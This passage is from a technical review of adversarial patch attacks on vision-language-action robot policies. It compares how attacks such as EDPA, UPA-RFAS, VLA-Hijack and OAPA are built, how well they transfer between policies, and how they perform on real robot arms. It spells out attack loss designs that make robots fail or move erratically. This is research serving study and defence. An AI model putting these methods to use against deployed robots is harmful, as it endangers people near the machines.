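The effect of the number of cameras is harder to assess. OpenVLA, the policy that failed completely, is the only one of the three without a wrist camera. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra view may make a policy more robust, but they note that the three policies also differ in other ways. For example, OpenVLA-OFT fails far less often than OpenVLA on clean images, so it may have more room for error. Xu and colleagues also suggest that OpenVLA's encoder relies too heavily on the appearance of robot arms, an idea that depends on what the encoder learned from robot data.

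In their tests of the two-camera policies, Xu and colleagues pasted a separate patch into each camera's image, because they couldn't work out in real time how one physical patch would look from both positions. They count this as a limitation that may have weakened the attack, but it could also have strengthened it. A sticker on the table would enter the wrist camera's view only at some moments, and its apparent size and angle would change as the arm moved, while a patch pasted into the wrist image is there in every frame. An attacker could get close to this by fixing a sticker to the gripper, but that requires touching the robot.

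Running the same policy with a patch on the main camera only, on the wrist camera only, and on both would show how much protection a second view gives, but this simple experiment is missing. Without it, the 62.0 and 31.4 points apply only to an attacker who controls part of both images.

### Two different results for π0

Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, included EDPA among the attacks they used to evaluate a defence. They optimised each patch on the Spatial suite and tested it on all four suites, with 100 attempts per suite. Their results for OpenVLA agree with the earlier ones. Under seven patch attacks, including EDPA, UADA, UPA and TMA, OpenVLA never succeeded in more than 10% of attempts in any suite, and most of its success rates were zero.

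Their results for π0 look very different. Under EDPA, π0 still succeeded in 72% of attempts on Spatial, 94% on Goal, 95% on Object and 65% on Long. Xu and colleagues had run almost the same test, using patches made on Spatial against π0 in the other suites. The next table shows the failure rates from both tests, in percent, all with patches made on Spatial.

| Suite | Xu's test, clean | Xu's test, EDPA | 2026 test, clean | 2026 test, EDPA |
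|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 3.5 | 29.8 | 5 | 28 |
| Object | 2.3 | 30.3 | 5 | 5 |
| Goal | 12.0 | 42.7 | 7 | 6 |
| Long | 40.8 | 71.9 | 15 | 35 |

The two groups agree on Spatial, where the attacker made the patch. The disagreement is about whether the patch keeps working in other scenes. Averaged over the other three suites, the failure rate rose by 30 points in the first test and by 6 in the second. (Xu and colleagues give 33.7 points for π0, which is what we get by subtracting the clean average of all four suites. Subtracting the clean average of the same three suites gives 29.9.)

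The gaps between the groups, 25 points on Object and 37 on both Goal and Long, are too large for chance to explain. With 100 attempts, a measured rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 points, and a rate of 35% has one of about 5 points.

The clean baseline explains part of the gap on Long. Without a patch, π0 failed 40.8% of the time there in the first test and only 15% in the second. A policy that already fails often is probably easier to make fail. The difference also suggests that the groups didn't run quite the same policy, and neither paper states which release of the π0 code it used. But on Object, the policy was reliable without a patch in both tests, and the attack worked in only one.

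Which cameras were patched may explain more. Xu and colleagues patched both views, while Wang, Li and Xu don't state whether they patched the wrist camera. If they patched only the main one, π0 had a clean close-up of whatever the gripper was approaching. That view might help a lot on Object but little on Spatial, where the damage was the same in both tests. Spatial tasks depend on where things are on the table, which the main camera shows better than a close-up does. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it.

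Other details could also matter, such as where each group placed the patch or how long they optimised it. Objects hidden by the patch are an unlikely cause, since a noise patch raised π0's failure rate by only 2 points on Object and 5.5 on Goal in the first test.

Wang, Li and Xu interpret their result as showing that EDPA has limited ability to transfer between tasks on π0. Lu and colleagues' UPA-RFAS, which also works mainly on the encoder's output, did little better. Under that attack, π0 had success rates of 53% on Spatial, 97% on Object, 85% on Goal and 70% on Long.

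π0 is still vulnerable to embedding-level attacks. In the same test, a third attack, from *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), cut its success rate to 12% on Spatial, 25% on Object, 40% on Goal and 8% on Long. The average failure rate was about 79%, compared with 8% on clean images. The attack was designed without reference to the policy's actions. One part of its loss pushes the image tokens away from their clean values, with extra weight on the squares the encoder attends to most, which tend to show the robot arm. The other part makes the tokens under the patch resemble the arm, using targets that alternate between the vectors for words such as "robot" and "claw" and the encoder's own tokens for a picture of the arm.

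EDPA's weak result in the 2026 test reflects its loss function at least as much as the policy. EDPA increases any change in the tokens, whether or not the policy relies on the squares that change. VLA-Hijack targets the squares that probably matter in every task, which may be why a patch made on Spatial scenes still worked elsewhere. For π0, EDPA's failure rates are therefore better read as a lower bound on the damage an attacker with access to the encoder can do.

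### What happens on real robots

An attack is easier with a patch pasted into a digital image than with a printed one, because the pasted patch always has exactly the right colours, always faces the camera, and stays visible even when the arm passes in front of it.

Wang and colleagues tested UADA on a UR10e arm with a single fixed webcam, using tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate and turning a pot upright. They randomly sheared and rotated the image during optimisation so that the patch would tolerate changes of viewpoint. Over 100 trials, the robot failed about 43% of the time. UADA patches made from real-world recordings and tested in simulation caused average failure rates of 97 to 100%, more than double the rate on the physical robot. Wang and colleagues still describe the arm's movements during successful attacks as erratic enough to endanger people nearby.

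The 43% failure rate covers only tasks that the robot completed without the patch, which sets the clean failure rate to zero. A robot that succeeds once can fail on the next try for ordinary reasons, so some of those failures may not be due to the patch. The paper also reports no results for a noise patch in the physical trials.

Li and colleagues printed a TMA patch that they had made for simulation and placed it in front of a Franka arm running π0-fast. The robot's task was to put a piece of fried chicken in a bin. It failed 42.5% of the time, and in one trial it lost control and crashed into the bin. Despite the apparent match, this is much weaker evidence than the UR10e result, because the paper gives no failure rate without the patch for this policy on the real arm. One retrained version, made for the hidden-trigger experiment, failed 40% of the time on clean inputs. If the attacked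 policy was about as reliable, the patch may have added very little to the failure rate. The 200 real-robot trials also seem to cover two other attacks, so the 42.5% is probably based on fewer than 200 trials.

The clearest physical result comes from Wang, Li and Xu, who tested OpenVLA on a WidowX arm with the task of putting a yellow duck in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with a UPA patch. Their defence brought this back up to 16. The baseline here is high, and the drop is too large to be luck. But the test covered only one task and one patch, again without a noise patch for comparison, and with 20 trials the true success rate under attack could plausibly be anywhere between 11% and 47%.

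All three experiments used action-level patches. There is much less physical evidence for attacks on the encoder. Xu and colleagues tested EDPA only in simulation, and Zhang and colleagues tested ADVLA only on digital images. Fu and colleagues describe their main evaluation as "Real-to-Sim", the reverse of a physical attack, meaning they make the patch with real-world data and then test it in a simulator.

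Two mixed attacks come closer. Lu and colleagues report that UPA-RFAS also works in physical trials. The patch is mainly optimised to shift the encoder's output after the projector, and they vary its position, skew and rotation during optimisation, which should help it work once printed. But they add a loss that draws the instruction words' attention to the patch, which requires part of the language model to compute. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind UADA) also reports lower success rates on real robots. The attacker sees only the first part of a task and has to make one fixed patch for the rest. The patch disturbs how the policy connects the instruction to the target object, but it also makes the arm's path more curved, which is a goal defined on the actions.

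There seems to be no physical test yet of a patch optimised on the encoder's output alone. We can't assume that such a patch would lose the same share of its effect as UADA did on the UR10e. UADA started from near-total failure on a policy that almost any patch defeats, while EDPA starts from a much smaller effect on π0. Its advantage over a noise patch there is about 27 points even in the more favourable of the two simulated tests.

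## Does a patch made on one policy break another?

A patch made on one policy usually harms closely related policies but has much less effect on policies from another family. The difference depends on where the patch lies in the scene and on what the two models share.

### From a base model to its derivatives

Xu and colleagues tested the case where the surrogate and victim are most closely related. They made EDPA patches on public base models and used them against policies that developers had fine-tuned from those models on LIBERO. The table gives average failure rates over the four suites, in percent.

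| Victim | Clean | Noise patch | Patch made on the base model | Patch made on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 75.1 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 29.8 | 64.8 |
| π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 46.1 |

The transferred patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 49.8 points. A noise patch raises it by 21.4 points, so the optimisation accounts for the other 28.4. The transferred patch raised the failure rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0 by 27.0 and 9.3 points, of which the optimisation accounts for 15.5 and 4.5 points respectively. A noise patch would therefore have caused a little under half of the increase for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT and about half for π0.

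The share of the optimisation's effect that transfers also differs between policies. A patch made on the victim beats a noise patch by 53 points on OpenVLA, 50 on OpenVLA-OFT and 27 on π0. The patch from the base model keeps about 53% of that advantage on OpenVLA, 31% on OpenVLA-OFT and 17% on π0. The effect on π0 is small but probably not due to chance, because each average covers 6,000 attempts and the base-model patch beat the noise patch by 3 to 6 points in every suite.

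OpenVLA-OFT's results differed widely between suites, which its average does not show. On Goal, the policy failed 32.8% of the time with the transferred patch, compared with 5.1% with a noise patch. On Spatial, the figures were 12.3% and 8.1%, so the attack hardly worked there.

Xu and colleagues don't name the base checkpoints, but they are probably the original OpenVLA, before LIBERO training, and the general release of π0. OpenVLA-OFT differs more from its base than the LIBERO versions of OpenVLA do, because its developers also added a wrist camera and a new action head. The base OpenVLA trained mostly on images from a fixed camera, so its encoder may not predict well how OpenVLA-OFT responds to a patch in the wrist view.

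### How UPA-RFAS builds a patch for unseen policies

EDPA has no special mechanism for transfer. Lu and colleagues designed UPA-RFAS for it. The attacker has full access to one surrogate and none to the victims, and optimises a single patch of the usual size. The patch maximises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$J = L_1 + \lambda_{con}L_{con} + \lambda_{PAD}L_{PAD} + \lambda_{PSM}L_{PSM}$$

$L_1$ and $L_{con}$ are the feature losses. Let $z_i$ be the surrogate's features for clean image $i$, measured after the projector, and $\tilde z_i$ its features for the same image with the patch. $L_1$ adds up the absolute changes in all the numbers that make up the features, so it rewards a large shift. The contrastive loss is

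$$L_{con} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(z_i,\tilde z_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(\cos(z_i,\tilde z_j)/\tau\right)}$$

Lu and colleagues use a loss with the same form as EDPA's patch contrastive loss, but it compares the images in a batch with each other, whereas EDPA compares squares within one image. They set $\tau$ to 0.07, which makes the loss very sensitive to small differences in similarity. In a batch of two images, if a clean image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own patched version and 0.6 to the other patched image, its loss is 0.01. If the patch lowers the first similarity to 0.6, the loss rises to 0.69, and at 0.5 it is 1.64. The attacker therefore gains most by making a clean image less similar to its own patched version than to another patched image.

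Before each round of changes to the patch, a hardening loop freezes the patch and searches for faint noise, at most 2 levels out of 255 per pixel, that reduces the feature losses and so partly undoes the patch's effect. The attacker then keeps the noise fixed and improves the patch against it for 50 steps. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, where adversarial images made on models trained to resist attacks transfer better to other models. Training a whole robot policy to resist attacks would take too much computation, so the noise imitates such a policy for one batch at a time.

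$L_{PAD}$, the attention loss, measures how the patch changes the attention that the instruction's words give to the image. It uses the last two attention layers of the surrogate's language model and the 30% of words that attend most strongly to the clean image. For each of these words, it compares the share of attention on each image square with and without the patch. The attacker's score rises when the squares under the patch take a larger share, and falls when the patch's gain doesn't exceed the largest gain of any other square by at least 0.1.

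The wording loss, $L_{PSM}$, averages the image tokens under the patch into one vector and pulls that vector towards the vectors for common robot phrases such as "pick up", "open" and "left". It also pushes the vector away from the one for the current instruction. A robot told to close a drawer would then receive image tokens that resemble a different command.

Both of these losses need the surrogate's language model, so only the feature losses are embedding-level.

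### From OpenVLA to OpenVLA-OFT

Lu and colleagues made patches on OpenVLA and tested them on π0 and two kinds of OpenVLA-OFT. One kind is a single model trained jointly on all four LIBERO suites, and the other is a set of four models, each trained on one suite. For comparison, they also transferred six variants of the action-level attacks by Wang and colleagues. The table gives average success rates in percent.

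| Surrogate's training data | Victim | Clean | Strongest action-level attack | UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long (simulation) | OpenVLA-OFT, joint | 98.25 | 41.25 | 5.75 |
| LIBERO-Long (simulation) | OpenVLA-OFT, separate | 97.00 | 60.75 | 43.50 |
| LIBERO-Long (simulation) | π0 | 92.00 | 88.50 | 86.00 |
| BridgeData V2 (real robots) | OpenVLA-OFT, joint | 98.25 | 65.00 | 40.25 |
| BridgeData V2 (real robots) | OpenVLA-OFT, separate | 97.00 | 84.50 | 61.50 |
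| BridgeData V2 (real robots) | π0 | 92.00 | 89.00 | 83.50 |

In Lu and colleagues' BridgeData results, "physical" refers to the surrogate, an OpenVLA trained on about 60,000 recordings of real robots. The victims still ran in the LIBERO simulator. In a separate demonstration on three tasks, a real robot failed every attempt with the patch in view, but this demonstration is not part of the table and has no success rates.

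Each suite had 100 attempts, so each average rests on 400. The standard error of a success rate $p$ over $n$ attempts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is at most 2.5 points here. A gap of 7 points or more between two averages is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, as is a gap of about 5 points when both averages are near 90%.

The drops from 98.25% to 5.75% and from 97.0% to 43.5% are far too large to be chance. UPA-RFAS also clearly beats the best action-level attack on both kinds of OpenVLA-OFT. On π0, the drop from 92% to 86% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it is probably real, but the true drop could be anywhere between 2 and 10 points. The 2.5-point gap between UPA-RFAS and the best action-level attack on π0 could easily be chance. With the BridgeData surrogate that gap is 5.5 points, which is borderline, especially since the comparison picks the best of six attacks.

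These tests also had no noise patch for comparison. That hardly matters for the joint OpenVLA-OFT, because nobody has seen a noise patch of this size do nearly that much damage. It does matter for π0, which lost 4.8 points on average to a noise patch in the tests by Xu and colleagues, nearly as much as it lost to the UPA-RFAS patch made on LIBERO-Long. Lu and colleagues chose positions where the patch doesn't hide objects, which should reduce the damage from random pixels. But OpenVLA lost about 5 points even to a noise patch that hid no objects in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The optimisation may therefore account for little or none of the 6-point drop on π0.

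Under attack, the separately trained OpenVLA-OFT models succeeded in only 3% of attempts on Long, the suite on which the surrogate trained, but in 66%, 43% and 62% on Spatial, Object and Goal. The joint model, trained on all four suites, succeeded in 10% or less on every suite. A patch may transfer best when surrogate and victim have trained on the same scenes. But the joint model also succeeded less often than the separate models when the surrogate had seen no LIBERO data (40.25% against 61.50%), so shared scenes can't be the whole explanation. Joint training may itself make the policy easier to disturb.

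The Long result also makes UPA-RFAS look better than it is on that suite, because four of the six action-level attacks also cut the separate OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 3% or 4%. Its advantage comes almost entirely from the other three suites, where it held the policy to 57% on average while those four attacks left it at about 80%.

### The feature losses do most of the work

Lu and colleagues removed parts of UPA-RFAS one at a time to see which ones matter. They used the BridgeData surrogate and the separately trained OpenVLA-OFT, with 400 attempts per row as before.

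| Removed from the attack | Success rate of OpenVLA-OFT (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.50 |
| Both feature losses | 85.75 |
| Contrastive loss only | 70.75 |
| $L_1$ only | 64.00 |
| Hardening loop | 62.25 |
| Attention loss | 62.50 |
| Wording loss | 63.50 |

Without the feature losses, the attack is no better than the action-level attacks, which left this policy at 84.5% to 90.25%. Removing these losses also removes the hardening loop, which works on them. Removing only the contrastive loss weakens the attack by 9 points, about 2.8 standard errors. Every other removal changes the result by 2.5 points or less, which could be due to chance.

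Lu and colleagues conclude that every component helps, since removing any of them raised the robot's success rate. Six changes in the same direction are some evidence for that, but 400 attempts are too few to confirm it for any single small change. The test does show that the part of the attack that works only on the encoder and projector accounts for nearly all of the transfer, so an attacker could drop the surrogate's language model with almost no loss.

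Another test suggests a source of variation besides chance between attempts. Lu and colleagues tried the wording loss with only action phrases ("put", "open") and with only direction words ("left", "top"). Success rose to 71.25% and 75.00%, which they take as evidence that the patch needs both kinds of phrase. But removing the wording loss gave 63.50%, and it would be strange if half of a loss were so much worse than none of it. Two patches made with nearly the same recipe may instead differ by several points because the optimisation ended in a different place. The standard errors above don't include that variation, and only repeated runs from different starting patches would measure it.

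Patch size matters more than any of these design choices. On the same victim, the success rate fell from 79.75% with a patch covering 3% of the image to 61.50% at 5%, 39.00% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%. Like the other tests of size, this one had no noise patches of matching sizes, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the patch blocking the view.

### The argument that two policies shift together

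Lu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect transfer. They fitted a linear map from one policy's visual features to another's, using the same images for both. The map explained 65.4% of the variance in the second policy's features. They also found directions in the two sets of features that correlate almost perfectly. From this they assume that the victim's features $f_\pi(x)$ are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's features $f_{\hat\pi}(x)$:

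$$f_\pi(x) = f_{\hat\pi}(x)\,A + e(x)$$

$A$ is a fixed matrix and $e(x)$ is whatever the linear map misses. Adding a patch changes that leftover part by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\Delta z$ is the shift that the patch causes in the surrogate's features and $\Delta g$ the shift it causes in the victim's, subtracting the equation for the clean image from the one for the patched image gives $\Delta g = \Delta z\,A + \Delta e$. The matrix can't shrink a vector by more than its smallest singular value, $\sigma_{min}$, and the leftover can cancel at most $\varepsilon$ of what remains. So

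$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \ge \sigma_{min}\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon$$

Suppose the surrogate's features shift by 10 units, $\sigma_{min}$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 2. The victim's features must then shift by at least 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 units. If $\sigma_{min}$ is 0.1 instead, the bound is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, which is uninformative because the length of a shift is never negative. The attacker would have to move the surrogate's features by more than 20 units to guarantee any shift in the victim's features.

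Lu and colleagues don't report $\sigma_{min}$ or $\varepsilon$, but their findings suggest that $\sigma_{min}$ is small. They interpret the measurements as a low-dimensional subspace shared by the two policies, inside a space with thousands of dimensions. Outside that subspace, the surrogate's features carry little information about the victim's, and a matrix that maps some directions to almost nothing has a smallest singular value close to zero. The bound depends on the direction in which the two policies agree least, which the near-perfect correlations don't describe because they come from the directions of best agreement. A bound restricted to the shared subspace could be useful, but it would need evidence that the patch moves the features within it.

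The part the linear map doesn't explain may also be large. If the map explains 65.4% of the variance, its typical error is $\sqrt{0.346}$, or about 59%, of the typical difference between an image's features and the average. Patched images also differ from those in ordinary recordings, so the map could fit them worse. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they measured the fit on patched images or which two policies they compared. If they compared OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT, for example, the result would be weak evidence about π0.

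They use a second version of the bound to justify the $L_1$ loss. It replaces length with the sum of absolute changes and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. OpenVLA's projector outputs vectors of 4,096 numbers, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 64. If the absolute changes in the earlier shift of 10 units add up to 200, and $\sigma_{min}$ is still 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ still 2, the new bound is 0.5 × 200 / 64 − 2, which is negative. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the shift moves the victim at all, while the first bound guaranteed a move of at least 3 units.

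A guaranteed shift wouldn't guarantee a failed task. The bound limits the size of the shift but not its direction, and the policy may not use the features that moved. A robot also gets a new image after each movement or group of movements, so it can correct a small error if the next image is good enough. Wang, Li and Xu tested whether it matters which features move by making UADA patches on OpenVLA with a penalty for changing the image tokens that show the robot. With a weak penalty, the attack distorted those tokens and usually succeeded. As the penalty grew, the attack weakened until it did about as much harm as a noise patch. The penalty also restricts the attacker in general, so this doesn't prove that shifts elsewhere are harmless. But it fits the idea that a patch needs to change particular features, which a bound on total shift doesn't capture.

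The linear argument therefore works better as a motivation for the feature losses than as an explanation of the results. The ablation is much stronger evidence for those losses.

### Policies from another family

π0 contains a SigLIP encoder, as OpenVLA does, so we might expect a patch that disturbs SigLIP to work on both. Yet the patches that nearly disabled the joint OpenVLA-OFT cost π0 only 6 points.

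The two policies differ in nearly everything else. OpenVLA also uses DINOv2, which π0 lacks, and a patch optimised on both encoders may get much of its effect from DINOv2. π0's SigLIP was trained on different robot recordings, which included wrist-camera images from the start. π0 also has a different projector and language model, plus extra camera views, proprioception and an action expert that OpenVLA lacks. OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera view and proprioception too but still failed badly, so those two can't be enough on their own to protect a policy.

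Action-level patches have had similar results on a different kind of VLA. Wang and colleagues pasted patches made on OpenVLA into the images given to LLaRA in a simulator called VIMA. LLaRA's failure rate rose by between 1 and 15 points across four levels of difficulty. There was again no noise patch for comparison, so some of that rise may have come from the patch covering part of the scene.

Some transferred patches do harm π0. In the *RefCloth* tests, EDPA patches made on OpenVLA-OFT harmed it clearly more than random patches did. VLA-Hijack, which targets the features of the robot arm, transfers more widely than UPA-RFAS.

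The strongest transfer to π0 comes from patches made on FastWAM, which is a world action model rather than a VLA. World action models are policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested patches made on FastWAM against two other world action models (LaWAM and Cosmos Policy), OpenVLA-OFT and π0. Their attack, OAPA, maximises the change in FastWAM's last internal vectors before it outputs movements, so it needs gradients through the whole surrogate. They also made new UPA-RFAS patches on FastWAM. Each success rate below, in percent, is an average over 400 attempts.

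| Policy | Clean | Noise patch | UPA-RFAS | OAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.50 | 62.25 | 48.75 | 35.25 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 81.00 | 41.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 74.50 | 41.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 66.25 | 49.25 |
| π0 | 93.00 | 76.25 | 49.00 | 24.25 |

π0 did worse under OAPA than FastWAM, the policy on which the patch was made. UPA-RFAS was also about as effective on π0 as on FastWAM, and its advantage over the noise patch was larger on π0 (27 points against 13.5). Closeness to the surrogate can't explain that. Some policies are just easier to disturb than others, whatever the patch came from.

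A UPA-RFAS patch left π0 at 86% when Lu and colleagues made it on OpenVLA and at 49% when Liu and colleagues made it on FastWAM. The two tests differed in both the surrogate and the patch's position. Lu and colleagues placed the patch so that it avoided the objects, while Liu and colleagues laid a 25-centimetre square under the first object the robot had to move. They rendered it in the scene, so both cameras saw it from their own angles and objects could hide parts of it.

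The OAPA patch was less effective when moved, unchanged, to three other spots on the table. With the patch under the object, π0's success rate was 24.25%. It was 72.75% with the patch at the lower left, 50.00% in the centre and 77.00% at the lower right. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose from 49.25% with the patch under the object to between 75.25% and 86.25% at the other spots. At the two outer spots, the optimised patch lowered π0's success rate about as much as random pixels did under the object. A patch placed far from the task could therefore seem not to transfer, even if it would in a better position.

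The patch's position also determined which part of the task went wrong. In six tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object. The five policies succeeded in 10 of 300 attempts. In 87% of the failed attempts, though only 63% for π0, the robot still moved the first object correctly. If the patch had ruined the policy's view of the whole scene, the robot should have failed on the first object too.

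These results don't show that the patch's effect on OpenVLA-OFT and π0 came through their SigLIP encoders. Liu and colleagues optimised the patch against the output end of FastWAM, not its image encoder, and they didn't design the comparison to separate policies that share an encoder from those that don't.

### Patches made before any robot training

The cleanest test of a shared encoder's role would be to make a patch using only the public SigLIP or DINOv2 and try it on several robot policies. No such test seems to have been published. The closest is in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, where Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) made patches on public vision-language models that had never been trained on robot data. They write that every earlier attack on VLAs needed some access to the target policy or to another VLA.

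Their vision attack uses only the vision-language model's encoder and projector. Like EDPA, it maximises a contrastive loss that confuses squares with each other. It also directly lowers the similarity between each clean token and its patched counterpart, which keeps pushing them apart after the contrastive loss has stopped growing. A second attack targets a middle layer of the language model and weakens signs of the objects, colours and positions that the instruction mentions. A joint attack combines the two. All patches cover 5% of the image and appear at random positions.

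Pang and colleagues made patches on Prismatic, which OpenVLA is based on. They also made patches on LLaVA-1.5, which has the same language model as OpenVLA, Llama 2, but a CLIP encoder, and on PaliGemma, which has a SigLIP encoder but a different language model. OpenVLA succeeded in 68.75% of attempts without a patch and 48.98% with a noise patch.

| Patch made on | Shared with OpenVLA | Success, vision attack (%) | Success, joint attack (%) |
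|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | SigLIP, DINOv2 and Llama 2 | 35.50 | 33.20 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 2 | 44.58 | 43.78 |
| PaliGemma | SigLIP | 49.03 | 48.73 |

The vision attack on Prismatic beat the noise patch by 13.5 points. On UniVLA, another policy that descends from Prismatic, it beat the noise patch by 19.5 points, cutting the success rate to 48.05%, compared with 67.55% under the noise patch. Some of the effect of an encoder attack therefore remains after the robot training that turned Prismatic into a policy, but it is much weaker than the effect of a patch made on OpenVLA itself, which causes near-total failure.

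The PaliGemma row is the most relevant to open policies that share an encoder family. PaliGemma and OpenVLA both contain a descendant of SigLIP, yet patches made on one affected the other no more than random pixels did. This might be because PaliGemma lacks DINOv2, because its training may have changed its copy of SigLIP, or because it has a different projector and the attack measures the tokens after that layer.

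Pang and colleagues also remade EDPA on Prismatic and found that it left OpenVLA at 46.2%, less than 3 points below the noise patch. When Xu and colleagues made EDPA patches on the base model, one step later in development, the optimisation made a difference of 28 points. Most of the attack's transfer seems to disappear between a robot policy and the model its developers started from. But these results come from different research groups, and Pang and colleagues ran a shorter optimisation. They also describe EDPA's contrastive loss as acting before the projector, while Xu and colleagues measure it after.

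π0.5 barely reacted even to patches made on its own ancestor, PaliGemma. It succeeded in 96.6% of attempts without a patch, 94.6% with a noise patch, and between 92.2% and 93.9% under the three attacks. Pang and colleagues suggest that training π0.5 changed PaliGemma's parameters so much that the ancestor is no longer a good guide. They also suggest that the gradual removal of noise in the action expert smooths out the disturbance.

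They tested neither explanation on its own, and there is evidence against relying on either. OpenVLA's developers also retrained all of its ancestor, Prismatic, but patches made on Prismatic still work on OpenVLA. π0 has the same kind of action expert as π0.5, but it failed three times out of four under the OAPA patch. Pang and colleagues put their patches at random positions, so π0.5 may have resisted partly because some patches landed far from anything relevant to the task.

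One comparison on π0.5 also counts against the ancestor idea. Pang and colleagues made a UADA patch on OpenVLA, designed to change that policy's movements. It lowered π0.5 to 87.7% when optimised on LIBERO images and to 82.9% when optimised on BridgeData. So an action-level patch from another policy family did more harm than any encoder patch made on π0.5's own ancestor. Lu and colleagues noticed that UADA patches closely resemble a robot gripper, and the ancestor's training gave it no particular reason to learn about grippers.

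## Is the weakness inherited or learned from robot data?

Attacks on the image tokens could work for two reasons. SigLIP, DINOv2 and CLIP could already be easy to mislead when developers download them, and the policies built on them could inherit that weakness. Or training on robot recordings could make the encoder depend on the look of the robot's arm, so that a patch can do harm by imitating an arm or disturbing the features of the real one. Both explanations could be partly true, but they call for different repairs. Developers could fix an inherited weakness once, in the public encoder, while a learned one would return each time they trained a new policy.

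### Encoders are fragile before any robot training

The strongest evidence that the weakness is inherited is VEAttack, which Mei and colleagues used to make captioning models fail almost completely by attacking only CLIP's encoder, with no robot data involved. They also found that altered images can mislead separately trained models. They made images on FARE, the attack-resistant copy of CLIP, and tested them on ALBEF, another image-text model, using a score that rises with the damage done. The attack scored 35.4% when ALBEF had to find the caption for an image and 48.8% when it had to find the image for a caption. DRA, an attack designed to transfer between models, scored 27.8% and 42.8% on the same tests with images made on ordinary CLIP. Image models therefore seem to share some weak points, though the damage to ALBEF was far from total.

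Researchers who build defences treat attacks through a public encoder as a standard threat. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes an attacker who downloads the encoder and makes images that mislead any classifier built on it, even after fine-tuning. *Dithering Defense* (2026) covers the encoders that robot policies use, with tests on DINOv2 for classification, segmentation, depth estimation and image retrieval, and separate tests on PaliGemma, the model π0 is built on.

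That threat model assumes the attack survives fine-tuning, but there is evidence that further training can change an encoder's weak points. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested attacks on systems that answer questions about pictures. Attack images made on ordinary CLIP had little effect on encoders trained to resist attacks, but images made on one resistant encoder worked better on the others. The resistant encoders were also most sensitive to similar regions of an image, which had almost nothing in common with the regions ordinary CLIP was most sensitive to.

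Encoders trained towards the same goal can therefore end up with the same weak points. Robot policies are also trained towards a shared goal, so they could share a weakness that none of them inherited. This is only an analogy, since that study did not involve robot training.

The evidence for inheritance is also incomplete because most of the damage was measured on CLIP, which OpenVLA and π0 don't contain. SigLIP's training is similar enough to CLIP's that we should expect similar faults, but DINOv2's training is quite different.

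### Robot training overwrites part of the encoder

A policy can inherit only the encoder properties that survive its robot training. *MAPS* (2025) and *VLA-GSE* (2026) both describe an earlier study, ReVLA, that examined the encoders inside OpenVLA. Its researchers estimated depth from DINOv2 features. The original DINOv2 did this well, but OpenVLA's copy gave nearly uniform depth maps. Their remedy was to move the encoder's weights partway back to the pretrained values.

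Other tests measured the whole model, so they are weaker evidence about the encoder. In *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025), OpenVLA did worse than its ancestor Prismatic in nearly every category, with the largest drops for traffic signs, arrows, public information signs and weather. Colour was the only exception, probably because it helps to control a robot and robot recordings contain it.

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on robot data alone. The model's score on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal share of ordinary picture questions didn't prevent the decline. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a score near zero more likely means that the model had stopped answering in words. The paper instead interprets the decline as a loss of visual understanding.

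Forgetting makes it more plausible that an encoder depends on robot arms, though it doesn't cause that dependence by itself. Training seems to keep whatever helps on the robot recordings, and an arm is in almost every frame. Forgetting may also be why patches made on Prismatic lose so much of their effect on OpenVLA.

### Patches that look like robot arms

The idea that the weakness is learned from robot data began when patches optimised in the UADA paper to push OpenVLA's movements off course came out resembling parts of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues saw the same in their EDPA patches, although EDPA's losses involve neither actions nor arms. The patches for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT looked more like a robot arm than those for π0.

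Xu and colleagues propose that the encoder overfits to the appearance of robot arms, for two reasons. Robot datasets are much smaller than the internet-scale collections used for pretraining, and most of their images come from a fixed outside camera, so the arm appears in every frame and fills much of it. They suggest that wrist-camera images help by making the training data more varied. OpenVLA was trained mainly on outside-camera images and is the weakest of the three policies. OpenVLA-OFT added a wrist camera during fine-tuning, after its encoder had already overfitted, and does somewhat better. π0 had wrist images from the start of its robot training and does best.

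The order fits the hypothesis, but nobody has trained the same policy with and without wrist images and then attacked both. "Overfitting" may also be the wrong word for OpenVLA. It gets no proprioceptive input and can find its gripper only in the image, so an encoder that represents the arm strongly helps it do the task.

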